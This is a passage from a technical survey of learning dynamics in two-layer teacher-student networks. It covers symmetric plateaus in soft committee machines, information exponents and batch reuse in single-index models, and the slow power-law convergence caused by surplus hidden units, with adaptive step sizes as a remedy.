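where ρ₀ is the initial matrix of overlaps with the teacher. This formula keeps the orientation of ρ₀ and discards its size. They then argue that the same expression, calculated from the current overlaps ρ(t), never changes during training. The equation for ρ multiplies it from the left by a matrix that depends on Q. If the student units start out exactly perpendicular, Q and ρρᵀ share the same principal directions throughout, so training stretches ρ along fixed directions but never rotates it. Since the expression is constant and equals S at any solution, the start fixes the end.

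They assume that the principal directions stay shared, and support this with numerical solutions in which the entries of S(t) stayed constant. In a test with p = 6 and p* = 3, the run that started at ρ₀ ended at the predicted solution. Runs from other random starts also reached zero loss, but at different points. The chance overlaps of size 1/√N therefore determine both how long the plateau lasts and which solution the network reaches after it.

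### The information exponent

The quadratic target with p* = 1 is a single-index model, meaning that the label is a function of one hidden projection z of the input. *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) classifies such problems by how flat the loss is at a random start. In the paper's setting, the population loss depends only on m, the correlation between the student's weight vector and the hidden direction, with both scaled to length one. The information exponent k is the degree of the first non-zero term when the loss is expanded in powers of m around m = 0.

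For k = 1 the loss has a slope from the start, as with the linearly correlated targets of the previous section. For k = 2 training starts near a strict saddle, and for k ≥ 3 near a degenerate one. The table shows how the amount of data one-pass SGD needs grows, omitting constants and extra logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent | Examples needed | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | 10,000 |
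| 2 | N log N | about 92,000 |
| 3 | N² | 100 million |
| 4 | N³ | 1 trillion |

For k ≥ 3, gradient flow starting at m ≈ 1/√N needs a time of order N^((k−2)/2) to escape the degenerate saddle. The steps must also be smaller by the same factor, because their accumulated noise would otherwise swamp the small initial correlation. Together, the longer time and smaller steps multiply the basic requirement of N examples by N^(k−2), giving N^(k−1).

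Ben Arous and colleagues prove that SGD succeeds with slightly more data than this and fails with much less. They also prove that, once the correlation reaches any fixed size, the rest of the descent needs at most on the order of N examples. For k ≥ 2, the search therefore uses almost all the data when N is large.

A small change to the target can change the exponent. The function z³ correlates with z, so its exponent is 1. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation and raises the exponent to 3, which multiplies the data requirement by N. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) points out that most functions have some linear or quadratic component, so exponents above 2 are unusual, though there are many exceptions.

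### Using the same examples again

The N^(k−1) law holds for one-pass SGD, but a second step on the same example can make the search much shorter. The first step moves the weights along x by an amount proportional to the label y. On the second step, this shift changes the unit's input by an amount proportional to y(x·x). *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) explains that even a step size of order 1/N has a large effect, since x·x is about N. The second gradient then contains powers of y, which may correlate with the hidden direction even if y doesn't. For y = z³ − 3z with z a standard Gaussian, the average of yz is 0, but the average of y³z is 324.

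*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) tested this target with N = 5,000 and a batch of 15,000 examples. Two gradient steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction, while training on fresh batches gave none. For polynomial targets in general, *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that reusing batches reduces the number of examples needed to nearly N, whatever the information exponent.

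This works only if the learning rate η of the first step is large enough. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that the term with yʲ is multiplied by (ηN)^(j−1). If η is much smaller than 1/N, the terms with higher powers of y become negligible and the requirement returns to N^(k−1).

The same gain is possible without reusing data, for example with a different loss function that introduces the powers of y directly. Tsiolis and colleagues also achieve it with the squared error, by updating the output weights with a large step before updating the hidden weights. This puts y² into the gradient, and nearly N examples are then enough if y² has information exponent 1 or 2. For z³ − 3z, the exponent of y² is 2.

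The generative exponent k*, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce, limits all such methods. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that when k* is above 2, every efficient algorithm needs at least about N^(k*/2) examples. It also constructs smooth targets with arbitrarily large k*. Simple batch reuse may not reach even the N^(k*/2) bound when k* is 3 or more, according to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026). High label noise can also create large gaps, even for targets that otherwise look favourable, according to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026).

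Transforming the label doesn't help with the quadratic target. Any function of z² has the same value at z and −z, so it never correlates with z, and the exponent stays at 2. In experiments by Dandi and colleagues, neither fresh nor reused batches worked on an even target of degree four.

Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, asked whether many passes over the data could still remove the factor log N. They found that this fails with the plain quadratic and a loss that rewards only the correlation between output and label. Gradient flow then converges to the top eigenvector of the sum of y·xxᵀ over the examples. Because the labels have no upper limit, a few extreme examples outweigh the signal unless there are at least about N log N examples. Capping the quadratic at a constant removes these extremes, and a number of examples proportional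 to N is then enough. One-pass SGD with the same capped function still needs N log N examples.

They also trained with the capped quadratic on the squared error, from a very small initialisation. A number of examples proportional to N was enough for exact recovery, but the search still took about log N steps. In simulations with ten examples per dimension, the number of steps to reach a given overlap grew in line with log N. Reusing the data therefore reduced the number of examples needed but did not remove the plateau.

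## A committee machine whose hidden units start out alike

A quadratic student can match its teacher with rotated mixtures of the teacher's weight vectors, but a student with S-shaped hidden units cannot. Each teacher unit needs student units of its own, and training has to determine which student unit copies which teacher unit. This produces a different plateau. The student finds the few relevant input directions fairly quickly, then stalls because its hidden units all compute nearly the same function.

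The usual model for studying this is the soft committee machine, a two-layer network whose output is a fixed-weight sum of its hidden units. Training changes only the weights into those units. For K student units, M teacher units and N independent Gaussian inputs ξ, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), in *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, define the outputs as

student = (√M/K) Σₖ g(Jₖ·ξ)

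teacher = (1/√M) Σₘ g(Bₘ·ξ)

where g(x) = erf(x/√2) rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is almost straight near zero. The teacher's weight vectors Bₘ are perpendicular and have length one. The student is overparameterised when K > M. It trains by one-pass SGD on half the squared error, with step size η/N. As in the quadratic network, for large N the overlaps R = J·B (student with teacher) and Q = J·J (student with student) follow deterministic equations. Time is α, the number of examples divided by N.

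### The symmetric plateau

In 1995, Saad and Solla solved these equations for three student units and three teacher units in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. In their solution, every student unit soon had the same overlap with every teacher unit, and the error stopped falling. Much later, each student unit aligned with a different teacher unit and the error dropped to zero. They called the first state symmetric, because swapping two student units or two teacher units leaves these overlaps unchanged, and the second specialised. Michael Biehl and co-workers studied the same model around the same time.

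The student units become alike because they all follow the same early signal, the average of label times input, which here points along the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. For small learning rates the equations then have a fixed point at

R* = 1/√(M(2M−1)), Q* = 1/(2M−1)

For M = 2 this gives R ≈ 0.41 and Q = 1/3. Every student unit has the weight vector 0.41(B₁ + B₂), so its output depends only on the sum of the two teacher projections, y₁ = B₁·ξ and y₂ = B₂·ξ. If both projections equal 3, the student outputs 1.39 and the teacher 1.41. If y₁ is 3 and y₂ is 0, the student outputs 1.10 and the teacher 0.71.

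Such inputs are unusual enough that the error on the plateau is small:

ε* = 1/6 − (M/π) arcsin(1/(2M))

The 1/6 is the error of a student whose output is always zero. For M = 2 the plateau error is about 0.0058, and it approaches 0.0075 for very wide teachers, so the student has removed more than 95% of the initial error by the time it stalls. Saad and Solla left the outputs unscaled, which multiplies the error by M, so their plateau error of 0.0203 for M = 3 corresponds to about 0.0068 here.

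*Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* reports that, when the learning rate is small, SGD also stalls on the plateau if it trains on a fixed training set instead of fresh data.

### How the units become different

The fixed point is a strict saddle. If all student units change in the same way, the output changes to first order, and gradient descent corrects the resulting error. But if one unit's weights move towards B₁ and another's move equally towards B₂, the two changes cancel in the output to first order, so gradient descent doesn't correct them. Because of the curvature of g, these changes slightly reduce the error, and the difference between the units grows exponentially.

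Saad and Solla calculated the time constant of this growth for K = M. If every teacher unit has the same number of student copies, the calculation carries over to wider students, and in the scaling used here it gives

τ = (K/η) · (π/2M) · √(2M−1) · (2M+1)^(3/2)

For M = 2, τ is about 15.2 K/η.

The factor K comes from each unit's 1/K share of the output, as in the quadratic network. The equations for the symmetric state do not otherwise depend on K, because K identical units with output weights proportional to 1/K compute the same function as M identical units with weights proportional to 1/M. Richert and colleagues confirmed both effects numerically for M = 2. The height of the plateau did not depend on K, and its length grew in proportion to K. Raising the learning rate in proportion to K made the curves for different K coincide.

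The length also depends on how different the units are at the start. Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, use a formula that Biehl and co-workers derived heuristically in 1996:

plateau length ≈ τ (D + ½ ln(N/σ²))

Here σ² is the variance of the student's initial weights and D is a constant of order one. This is the logarithmic law of a strict saddle, with a starting distance of σ/√N. For M = 2, N = 10,000, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, ignoring D, a student with 2 units needs about 14 million examples to leave the plateau, and one with 8 units needs 56 million. Raising η to 0.4 brings the wider student back to 14 million, so extra width alone does not shorten the plateau here.

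A plateau length measured in one experiment can therefore mislead. Saad and Solla drew their initial overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹², whereas a random start with 10,000 inputs gives overlaps of about 0.01. The logarithm of the inverse overlap is about 28 for theirs and 5 for the random start, so their plateau is several times longer than an ordinary start would produce.

If the teacher's units have different strengths, the student leaves the plateau in stages, learning the most important teacher units first. Worschech and Rosenow mention that Biehl and co-workers saw several plateaus in a single run, and that the number of plateaus depended on K, M and η.

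### Three units on one teacher unit, one on the other

Richert and colleagues assume that K/M is a whole number, and in their solution after the plateau, every teacher unit has the same number of copies. In their example with K = 4 and M = 2, two student units copy B₁ and two copy B₂. The final approach to zero error is then slower than for K = M. A random start doesn't guarantee that the student units split evenly in this way, however.

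With fixed output weights, a 3-to-1 split can't reproduce the teacher. Three copies of B₁ and one of B₂ give (√2/4)(3g(y₁) + g(y₂)), while the teacher gives (√2/4)(2g(y₁) + 2g(y₂)). The lone unit would have to output 2g(y₂), which can approach 2, but no unit's output exceeds 1. With trainable output weights, the split can match the teacher exactly, using weights of about 0.236 for the three copies and 0.707 for the lone unit. It can also match with fixed output weights if the units are ReLUs, which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit's output is proportional to the length of its weight vector, so the lone unit's vector can double in length while the other three shrink to two thirds of theirs.

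For the erf network, one of the three units has to move from B₁ to B₂. Gradient flow gives the force on student unit i:

dJᵢ/dα = (η/K) E[g′(Jᵢ·ξ) · e · ξ], with e = Σₘ g(yₘ) − (M/K) Σₖ g(Jₖ·ξ)

The force towards B₂ is the average of the remaining error e times y₂, weighted by the slope of unit i's activation. With three exact copies of B₁ and one of B₂, e is ½(g(y₂) − g(y₁)), and the force on each of the three units towards B₂ is strong, at (η/K)/(2π), or about 0.16 η/K. The error in this state is 1/24, about seven times the error on the plateau. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so a run that has just left the plateau can't reach this state.

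The difficulty is that the same force acts on all three units, so each tilts a little towards B₂. The lone unit also grows longer, and together the four units supply most of the missing output without any of the three switching from B₁ to B₂. *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, by Saad and Solla, gives the full equations, from which the end point can be calculated. If the three units stay identical, the forces vanish when each of them is about 0.61B₁ + 0.22B₂ and the lone unit is about −0.16B₁ + 1.57B₂.

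| Four student units, two teacher units | Error |
|---|---|
| Output always zero | 0.167 |
| Three exact copies of B₁, one of B₂ | 0.042 |
| Symmetric plateau | 0.0058 |
| 3-to-1 split after all units have adjusted | 0.0016 |
| Two exact copies of each | 0 |

By then the units have cancelled about 96% of the part of the mismatch that is linear in y₁ and y₂. The remaining mismatch comes almost entirely from the curvature of g and exerts no net force on any of the three units.

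A surplus unit can still leave, because this state is also a strict saddle. If one of the three leans slightly more towards B₂ than the others, the leftover error amplifies the difference with a time constant of about 112/η, compared with 61/η on the symmetric plateau of the same network. These figures come from solving the published equations for one small case with a small learning rate, and no paper reports them. They suggest that a 3-to-1 split in this network delays training a second time but doesn't trap it permanently.

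The force gets weaker as the student gets wider. One misplaced unit among K exact copies leaves an error of M/(3K²), which is 0.042 for K = 4 and 0.0004 for K = 40 when M = 2. The remaining error e shrinks like 1/K, and the gradient on each unit carries another factor 1/K. Raising the learning rate in proportion to K compensates for only one of these factors. One misplaced unit therefore adds little error in a wide student, and the gradient does little to correct it.

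### How often uneven splits occur

Neither the 2021 paper nor its authors' follow-ups report how often runs end in an uneven split, and there seem to be no published counts for committee machines with erf units and fixed output weights.

The start of the process can be calculated, though. For K = 4 and M = 2, each unit has a difference between its overlap with B₁ and its overlap with B₂. On the plateau, the average of these four differences stays near zero while the deviations from it grow in fixed proportions. A unit therefore comes to lean toward B₁ if its difference started above the average of the four, and toward B₂ if it started below. With Gaussian starting overlaps, three units lean one way and one leans the other in about 35% of starts. The share of runs that end in a 3-to-1 split could be far smaller, because the three units rarely lean by equal amounts and the differences between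 them keep growing. With K = M = 2 an uneven split can't occur, since one of two unequal numbers is always above their average and the other below.

Work on related models suggests that the squared error helps to spread the units out. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyses students that start from very small weights, so the units hardly affect one another at first. Once one unit has fitted a teacher direction, that direction drops out of the loss, and the remaining units turn to directions that have not been learned yet. In a committee machine with fixed weights √M/K, a direction drops out later, because a teacher unit keeps attracting student units until about K/M of them have aligned with it.

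Without this mechanism, a surplus of units doesn't guarantee that the student covers every direction. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) studies a loss that depends only on the correlation between output and label, so the student units don't interact. Each unit learns the teacher direction it started closest to, which makes covering all M directions a coupon collector problem. With γM student units, for any constant γ, the chance of missing at least one direction is more than e^(−γ), which is 14% when there are twice as many student units as teacher units. Letting γ grow like ln M is enough. The paper suggests, without a full proof, that a constant γ is enough under the squared error.

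Some committee machines have permanent traps. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019) examines students with as many hidden units as the teacher. It uses equilibrium statistical physics, which describes the typical state of a network after long noisy training on a fixed dataset. With three or more sigmoidal hidden units, specialised states coexist with poorly performing ones even for very large training sets. With ReLU units, the change to specialised states is gradual, and the two competing specialised states generalise about equally well.

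*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that, for ReLU networks with features in a plane and positive output weights, a local minimum above the global one exists at every student width of three or more units. If the teacher has m units, a critical point with all output weights positive has at most 2m different student directions, so some units must share a direction when the student has more than 2m units. The proof doesn't give the probability that training ends in such a minimum. The nearest published counts are in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017), where bad minima were common for ReLU students as wide as the teacher and rare for students with one extra unit. The paper doesn't group these minima by how the student units divide among the teacher units.

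### What changes when the output scaling changes

The equal sharing in Richert's solution depends on the output weights √M/K. In Saad and Solla's version every output weight is 1, so K full-length copies would make the output too large. A student with K > M then ends with M specialised units, while the weight vectors of the other K − M shrink to zero. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) shows that, with noisy labels, each of these extra units adds error, so a wider student ends with a larger error. With the rescaled outputs, the final error instead fell roughly like 1/K for K = 2, 4 and 6 in Richert and colleagues' simulations with a noisy two-unit teacher.

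Whether width lowers the plateau also depends on the setup. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, extend the theory to ReLU students that may have more units than inputs. They fix the length of every student weight vector and calculate equilibrium states for a given amount of data instead of following training over time. The student again stays on a symmetric plateau until the amount of data passes a threshold. When M is much smaller than N, this threshold is a rescaled dataset size of about 2π, largely independent of K/M.

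But the plateau gets lower with width. For large M and K, their formula puts its height at about 0.045(1 + M/K), which is 0.091 for K = M and 0.068 for K = 2M. Because the student's weight vectors have a fixed length, they can't shrink onto the shared teacher direction. They keep random components, whose effect on the output averages out over more units. In Richert's small-learning-rate dynamics these components disappear anyway, so there is nothing for extra units to average out. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2025), in *The Role of the Learning Rate in Layered Neural Networks*, also moved to ReLU units and derived the training dynamics for any learning rate.

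### Data with uneven variance

All the results so far assume that the inputs vary equally in every direction, which real data don't. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, asked why plateaus are prominent in theory but seldom seen in practice. They trained small ReLU networks 100 times each on Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, and on MNIST. Plateaus appeared in the Iris runs but not in the MNIST runs. The results were much the same when they used one network for both datasets and had a two-unit teacher supply the labels.

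To explain this, they extended Saad and Solla's equations to inputs with any covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together. The equations depend on the data only through this matrix's eigenvalues, the variances along its principal directions. They then solved the equations for K = M = 2, treating the run as on a plateau whenever the logarithm of the loss fell at less than half its final rate.

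The first factor is the overall size of the inputs. As their common variance shrinks, the plateau gets longer and lower. Its length grows faster than the inverse of the variance, whereas in a linear network the slowdown would be exactly the inverse. The average variance is about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST. Yoshida and Okada therefore consider it possible that MNIST training has a plateau so long and low that nobody notices it. Training could still be on that plateau even if the error curve is smooth and ends at a small value.

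The second factor is how much the variance differs between directions. The average variance was fixed at 1, and half of the directions had a larger variance than the other half. The plateau got shorter as the gap between the two variances widened.

Worschech and Rosenow took this further with L different variances that fall off as a power law, a pattern common in real datasets. For K = M = 2 and 1,024 inputs, the plateau got shorter as L grew until it disappeared. For large M and L, they find that the escape time scales as

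τ ~ M²/(ηL)

so doubling the number of distinct variances roughly halves it, while doubling the number of hidden units in both networks quadruples it. The plateau can also vary in height and length from one random start to the next, even for very large N, because with uneven variances the relevant overlaps among teacher units no longer average out.

This saving is followed by slower learning later in training. With equal variances, the error falls exponentially after specialisation. With a power-law spectrum, it falls only as a power of time for a long stretch, because the student learns the low-variance directions slowly. An uneven spectrum can therefore make the delay less visible by spreading it over the rest of training.

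Both studies of uneven variance cover only students with as many units as the teacher. It is still an open question whether uneven variance also helps a surplus student unit move to a teacher unit that the other student units fit poorly.

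## Surplus neurons and the slow final approach

A student committee machine with twice as many hidden units as its teacher can leave the symmetric plateau, split its units evenly among the teacher's, and approach zero error. But it takes far longer to get there than a student the same size as the teacher. This is because, when several student units together fit one teacher unit, the loss depends strongly on their combined output and only weakly on how they differ from one another. The delay is not caused by a saddle or a bad local minimum.

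### Why differences between copies fade slowly

Suppose two student units both copy the teacher unit B₁. Write their weight vectors as B₁ + a + d and B₁ + a − d, so that a is the error they share and d is half the difference between them. With y₁ = B₁·ξ and small a and d, their summed output is

g(J₁·ξ) + g(J₂·ξ) ≈ 2g(y₁) + 2g′(y₁)(a·ξ) + g″(y₁)(d·ξ)²

The first term is the teacher's output. The shared error a changes the output in proportion to its size, but the first-order effects of +d and −d cancel, leaving only a term in d². The loss squares the output error, so it grows like a² for the shared error and like d⁴ for the difference. The restoring force is therefore proportional to a for the shared error and to d³ for the difference, so making d ten times smaller weakens its force a thousandfold. A direction like this, with no restoring force to first order, is called a soft mode.

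A shared error a can cancel only part of the effect of d. Suppose the copies differ only in length, so that a and d are numbers multiplying B₁. For the erf units used here, g″(y) = −y·g′(y), and the output changes by g′(y)(2ay − d²y³). A suitable a offsets the cubic term on average, but no multiple of y equals y³ for every input. The remaining loss eventually pushes the copies together.

Richert and colleagues worked this out for four student units and two teacher units. They wrote the two copies of B₁ as

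J₁ = (1 + λ₁)B₁ + λ₂B₂

J₂ = (1 + λ₃)B₁ + λ₄B₂

and gave the two copies of B₂ the same form with the teacher vectors swapped. To first order, the four small numbers λ decay at four rates. Two of these are (±√129 − 8√3)η/(72π), or about −0.011η and −0.111η, and belong to errors that the copies share. The other two are exactly zero. They belong to the changes in which λ₁ and λ₃ move in opposite directions, or λ₂ and λ₄ do, which are the differences between the two copies along B₁ and along B₂.

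For these soft modes, the first force that does not vanish is cubic:

df/dα = −c f³

where α is the number of examples per input dimension. It follows that 1/f² grows at the constant rate 2c, so f = (f₀⁻² + 2cα)^(−1/2), which falls as α^(−1/2) at late times. The shared errors cannot die out exponentially either, because the squares of the soft modes keep feeding them, and they fall as 1/α. Each copy therefore misses its target by an amount of order 1/√α, while the average of the two copies misses by only about 1/α. The error falls as α^(−2), and Richert and colleagues found the same power when they solved the full equations numerically. With K = M there are no copies to differ, and the error falls exponentially.

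In the smallest example, with one teacher unit and two student units that differ only in length, the same equations give c ≈ 0.020η. Shrinking d from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 240,000/η examples per input dimension, whereas a shared error shrinks by the same factor in about 38/η. However, the error is only about 10⁻⁶ when d is 0.1, so the delay matters only when the match must be very accurate.

### One ReLU neuron learned by several

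*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) gives the strongest proof of such a slow-down. The teacher is a single ReLU unit with weight vector v, and the student is an unweighted sum of n ReLU units with weight vectors w₁, …, wₙ. The student starts from small random weights and trains on the population loss with Gaussian inputs. Earlier work had shown that the loss falls exponentially when n = 1. For every n ≥ 2, Xu and Du prove matching upper and lower bounds on the loss of order t^(−3).

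The exponent differs from the committee machine's because a ReLU has a kink. Suppose two units have weight vectors that add up to v and are tilted away from it by a small angle θ on opposite sides. If an input activates both units, their sum is exactly v·x, and if it activates neither, the sum is zero. Both outputs are correct, so the pair makes errors only in the thin wedge of inputs that activate one unit but not the other. The share of inputs in that wedge is proportional to θ, and the squared error inside it to θ². The loss is therefore proportional to θ³ and the restoring force to θ². Because θ shrinks at a rate proportional to its own square, it falls as 1/t, and the loss falls as t^(−3).

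Xu and Du work through this mirror-image pair as a toy case. Let λ be the sideways part of each weight vector, measured in units of the teacher's length. Once the two vectors add up to v, their equations reduce to

dλ/dt ≈ −(2/π)λ²

For a teacher of length one, the loss at late times is about (π²/6)/t³, whatever the initial tilt. It reaches 10⁻⁶ at a time of about 118 and 10⁻⁹ at about 1,180. With a single student unit near the solution, the loss is proportional to e^(−t), so it falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ in about 7 units of time.

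### The three phases of the proof

Xu and Du prove their upper bound by following gradient descent from a random start. In the first phase, the student's output is negligible, so the units hardly affect one another. In high dimensions, each unit's weight vector starts at an angle between 60 and 120 degrees to the teacher's weight vector v. Each step adds to the unit's weight vector a mixture of its own direction and v, which turns it towards v. By the end of the phase, all the units are nearly parallel to v, and their lengths along v differ by at most a factor of two.

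The units then grow. The missing length, which is the teacher's length minus the sum of the student units' projections on v, is multiplied by about 1 − nη/2 at each step, so it shrinks exponentially, and faster with more units. This phase ends when the missing length is no longer much larger than the errors caused by the remaining tilts.

In the last phase, only those tilts matter. Xu and Du prove that the gradient can't be too small for a given loss:

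‖∇L‖ ≥ C·L^(2/3)

The proof compares the weights with a nearby perfect solution, in which every unit points along v and keeps its share of the total length. The distance to that solution is at most of order L^(1/3), and the gradient must be steep enough to remove a loss of L over that distance, so its norm is at least of order L^(2/3). Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so L^(−1/3) grows at least linearly in time, and the loss falls at least as fast as t^(−3).

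The same inequality helps the proof rule out student units shrinking to nothing, which matters because the loss isn't smooth where a unit's weight vector is zero. A loss of t^(−3) comes with gradients of order t^(−2), whose sum over all time is finite, so no unit moves far. A weaker inequality that Zhou, Ge and Jin proved in 2021, with L in place of L^(2/3), gives only a loss and gradient of order 1/t. Gradients of that order have an infinite sum, so this bound would not be enough to keep the units away from zero.

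### Measuring how far apart the neurons are

The lower bound rests on a single number that tracks the disagreement between student units. Let zᵢ be the part of wᵢ perpendicular to v. Xu and Du define

Z = Σ_{i<j} ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

They show that Z shrinks at a rate at most proportional to Z², so it stays above a constant times 1/t. They also show that the loss is at least a constant times Z³, so it can't fall faster than t^(−3). With one student unit there are no pairs, so Z is zero and this bound doesn't limit how fast the loss falls.

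Z is also zero for two kinds of start with n ≥ 2, and both converge exponentially. In the first, every student unit already points along v. In the second, all the units are identical and act like one unit with a larger step size. A random start has zero probability of being either. The second is also unstable, because gradient flow drives apart units whose sideways parts point in nearly the same direction.

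The two bounds agree on the power of t but not on the effect of width. For large n, the upper bound on the loss grows as n⁴, and the constant in the lower bound shrinks as n^(−17). The theorem therefore leaves open whether a student with 20 units is slower than one with 2. It also requires starting weights n^(−4226) times the size of the teacher's. For two units that factor is about 10^(−1272), too small for standard floating-point numbers to represent. The experiments suggest that this condition is an artefact of the proof. With initial weights of standard deviation 0.1, the slow-down appeared for every n ≥ 2 that Xu and Du tried, and the measured exponent slowly approached −3.

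### What a thousandfold smaller loss costs

Both power laws follow from one rule. If the loss grows as x^k, where x is the distance along the flattest direction, then under gradient flow x shrinks as t^(−1/(k−2)) and the loss as t^(−k/(k−2)). The loss therefore falls as t^(−3) for k = 3 and t^(−2) for k = 4, and the exponent approaches −1 as k grows. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves the law for even k ≥ 4 and shows that momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, leaves the exponent unchanged.

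Cutting the loss a thousandfold takes 10 times the total training time under t^(−3) and about 32 times under α^(−2). Under exponential decay, it takes a fixed number of extra steps. The table assumes that each run already follows its decay law and that all runs have the same loss at step 1,000. The exponential column uses the rate of a single ReLU unit at a step size of 0.05, which gives about 140 steps per thousandfold cut.

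| Further thousandfold cuts in the loss | Total steps, exponential | Total steps, t^(−3) | Total steps, α^(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,140 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1,280 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 1,420 | 1 million | 32 million |

A run with surplus units can therefore be heading for a perfect solution but be far from it when the training budget runs out. Surplus units can still help by making a perfect solution easier to reach, as Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) found in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* for ReLU students with several teacher units.

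### Noisy labels

The slow approach matters most when the labels are exact. With noisy labels, the error of one-pass SGD at a constant step size stops following the power law and levels off above zero, because each noisy example pushes the weights slightly off target.

With output weights of √M/K, this floor fell roughly as 1/K in the simulations by Richert and colleagues, which used label noise of variance 0.01 and η = 1.

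The update rule suggests that the wide student reaches a lower floor because it effectively takes smaller steps, which reduces jitter around the solution. Identical units receive identical updates, so a four-unit student made of two identical pairs follows the same path as a two-unit student with half the step size. If this is the whole explanation, the two-unit student could reach the same floor by taking smaller steps, and the wide student would lose its advantage if its step size grew in proportion to K to shorten the plateau. The simulations kept η fixed, so they don't test this.

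The gain also depends on the output scaling. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* calculates the floor when every output weight stays at 1. For label noise of variance σ² and small η it is

(σ²η/2π)(K − M + M/√3)

With M = 2, a student with 4 units ends with 2.7 times the error of a student with 2 units, and one with 6 ends with 4.5 times. With the step size reduced to 1/K, the error still rose with width before levelling off. When SGD trained the output weights too, students with S-shaped units reached solutions that average over several copies, and their error fell with width. Richert and colleagues showed that a suitable fixed scaling can achieve this without training the output weights.

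### The same slow-down in matrix sensing

Matrix sensing is the task of recovering an unknown matrix of low rank r from linear measurements of its entries. If the matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, a common method is to write the estimate as XXᵀ, where X has k columns, and run gradient descent on X. Since r is usually unknown, practitioners choose k larger than r to be safe. The quadratic student network has the same structure, since its summed output Σ(wₖ·x)² equals xᵀWᵀWx.

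*How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (Xiong, Ding and Du, 2023) proves that with k > r the squared error of the estimate can't fall faster than 1/T² after T steps, whereas with k = r it falls exponentially. The part of X that represents the true matrix converges quickly, but the redundant part shrinks to zero slowly. The simplest example is a single number x with a target of zero. The loss is ½x⁴, so the gradient is cubic and x² falls as 1/t.

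Using two separate factors, FGᵀ, removes the power law even when the true matrix is symmetric. In the one-number version, the loss is ½(fg)² and gradient flow keeps f² − g² constant, as in linear chains. If f² − g² = δ > 0, then f² never drops below δ and g shrinks at a rate of at least δ, so the imbalance between the factors makes convergence exponential. For the full problem, Xiong and colleagues prove a rate proportional to s², where s is the scale of the initial weights. Starting at s = 0.01 therefore gives exponential convergence in principle, but at a rate of order 10⁻⁴. They show that the dependence on s is unavoidable in the worst case, then remove it with a variant of gradient descent that increases the imbalance in one step near the solution.

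### Steps that grow as the gradient shrinks

The power laws assume a constant step size. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, use the function x⁴/4 to show that an adaptive step size can converge much faster. With a constant step size η, each update multiplies x by 1 − ηx², which approaches 1 as x shrinks, so convergence slows. Polyak's rule sets the step size to the loss above its minimum divided by the squared gradient, which is 1/(4x²) here. Each update then multiplies x by ¾, so convergence is exponential.

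A network has both steep and flat directions, and a step long enough for the flat ones overshoots in the steep ones. Davis and colleagues therefore use many short steps to bring the weights back to a "ravine" where only the flat directions remain, followed by one long Polyak step. Near a solution, this method gets within a distance ε of it in a number of gradient evaluations proportional to log²(1/ε).

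They apply the method to Xu and Du's problem with two student units, where the ravine is the set of weights with w₁ + w₂ = v. In a test with 100 inputs, constant steps alone and Polyak steps alone both kept converging at a power-law rate, while 50 rounds of 100 short steps and one long step converged almost exponentially. The proof covers only n = 2 and assumes that training starts near the solution. The rule also requires knowing the lowest possible loss, although a lower bound such as zero is enough with some extra computation.

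The algorithm in *A short proof of near-linear convergence of adaptive gradient descent* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2026) takes a long step whenever the ratio of the loss to ‖∇L‖^(4/3) exceeds a threshold, rather than on a fixed schedule. This ratio stays constant along a direction of quartic growth and tends to zero along a quadratic one. On two test functions of two variables, the algorithm came within 10⁻⁶ of the minimum in 66 and 80 steps. The proof requires a convex loss, which rules out the committee machine, where the best shared error a varies in proportion to d² and the ravine therefore curves in a way that a convex function doesn't allow. The 2024 theorem permits such curves.

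Adam, the most widely used optimiser in deep learning, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which lengthens its steps automatically. Bai and colleagues prove that on xᵏ/k, for even k ≥ 4, Adam with a constant learning rate converges exponentially once it is close enough to the minimum, provided its averaging constants β₁ and β₂ satisfy certain conditions. For k = 4, each step multiplies the loss by β₂. At the common setting of β₂ = 0.999, reducing the loss a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps, however small the loss already is.

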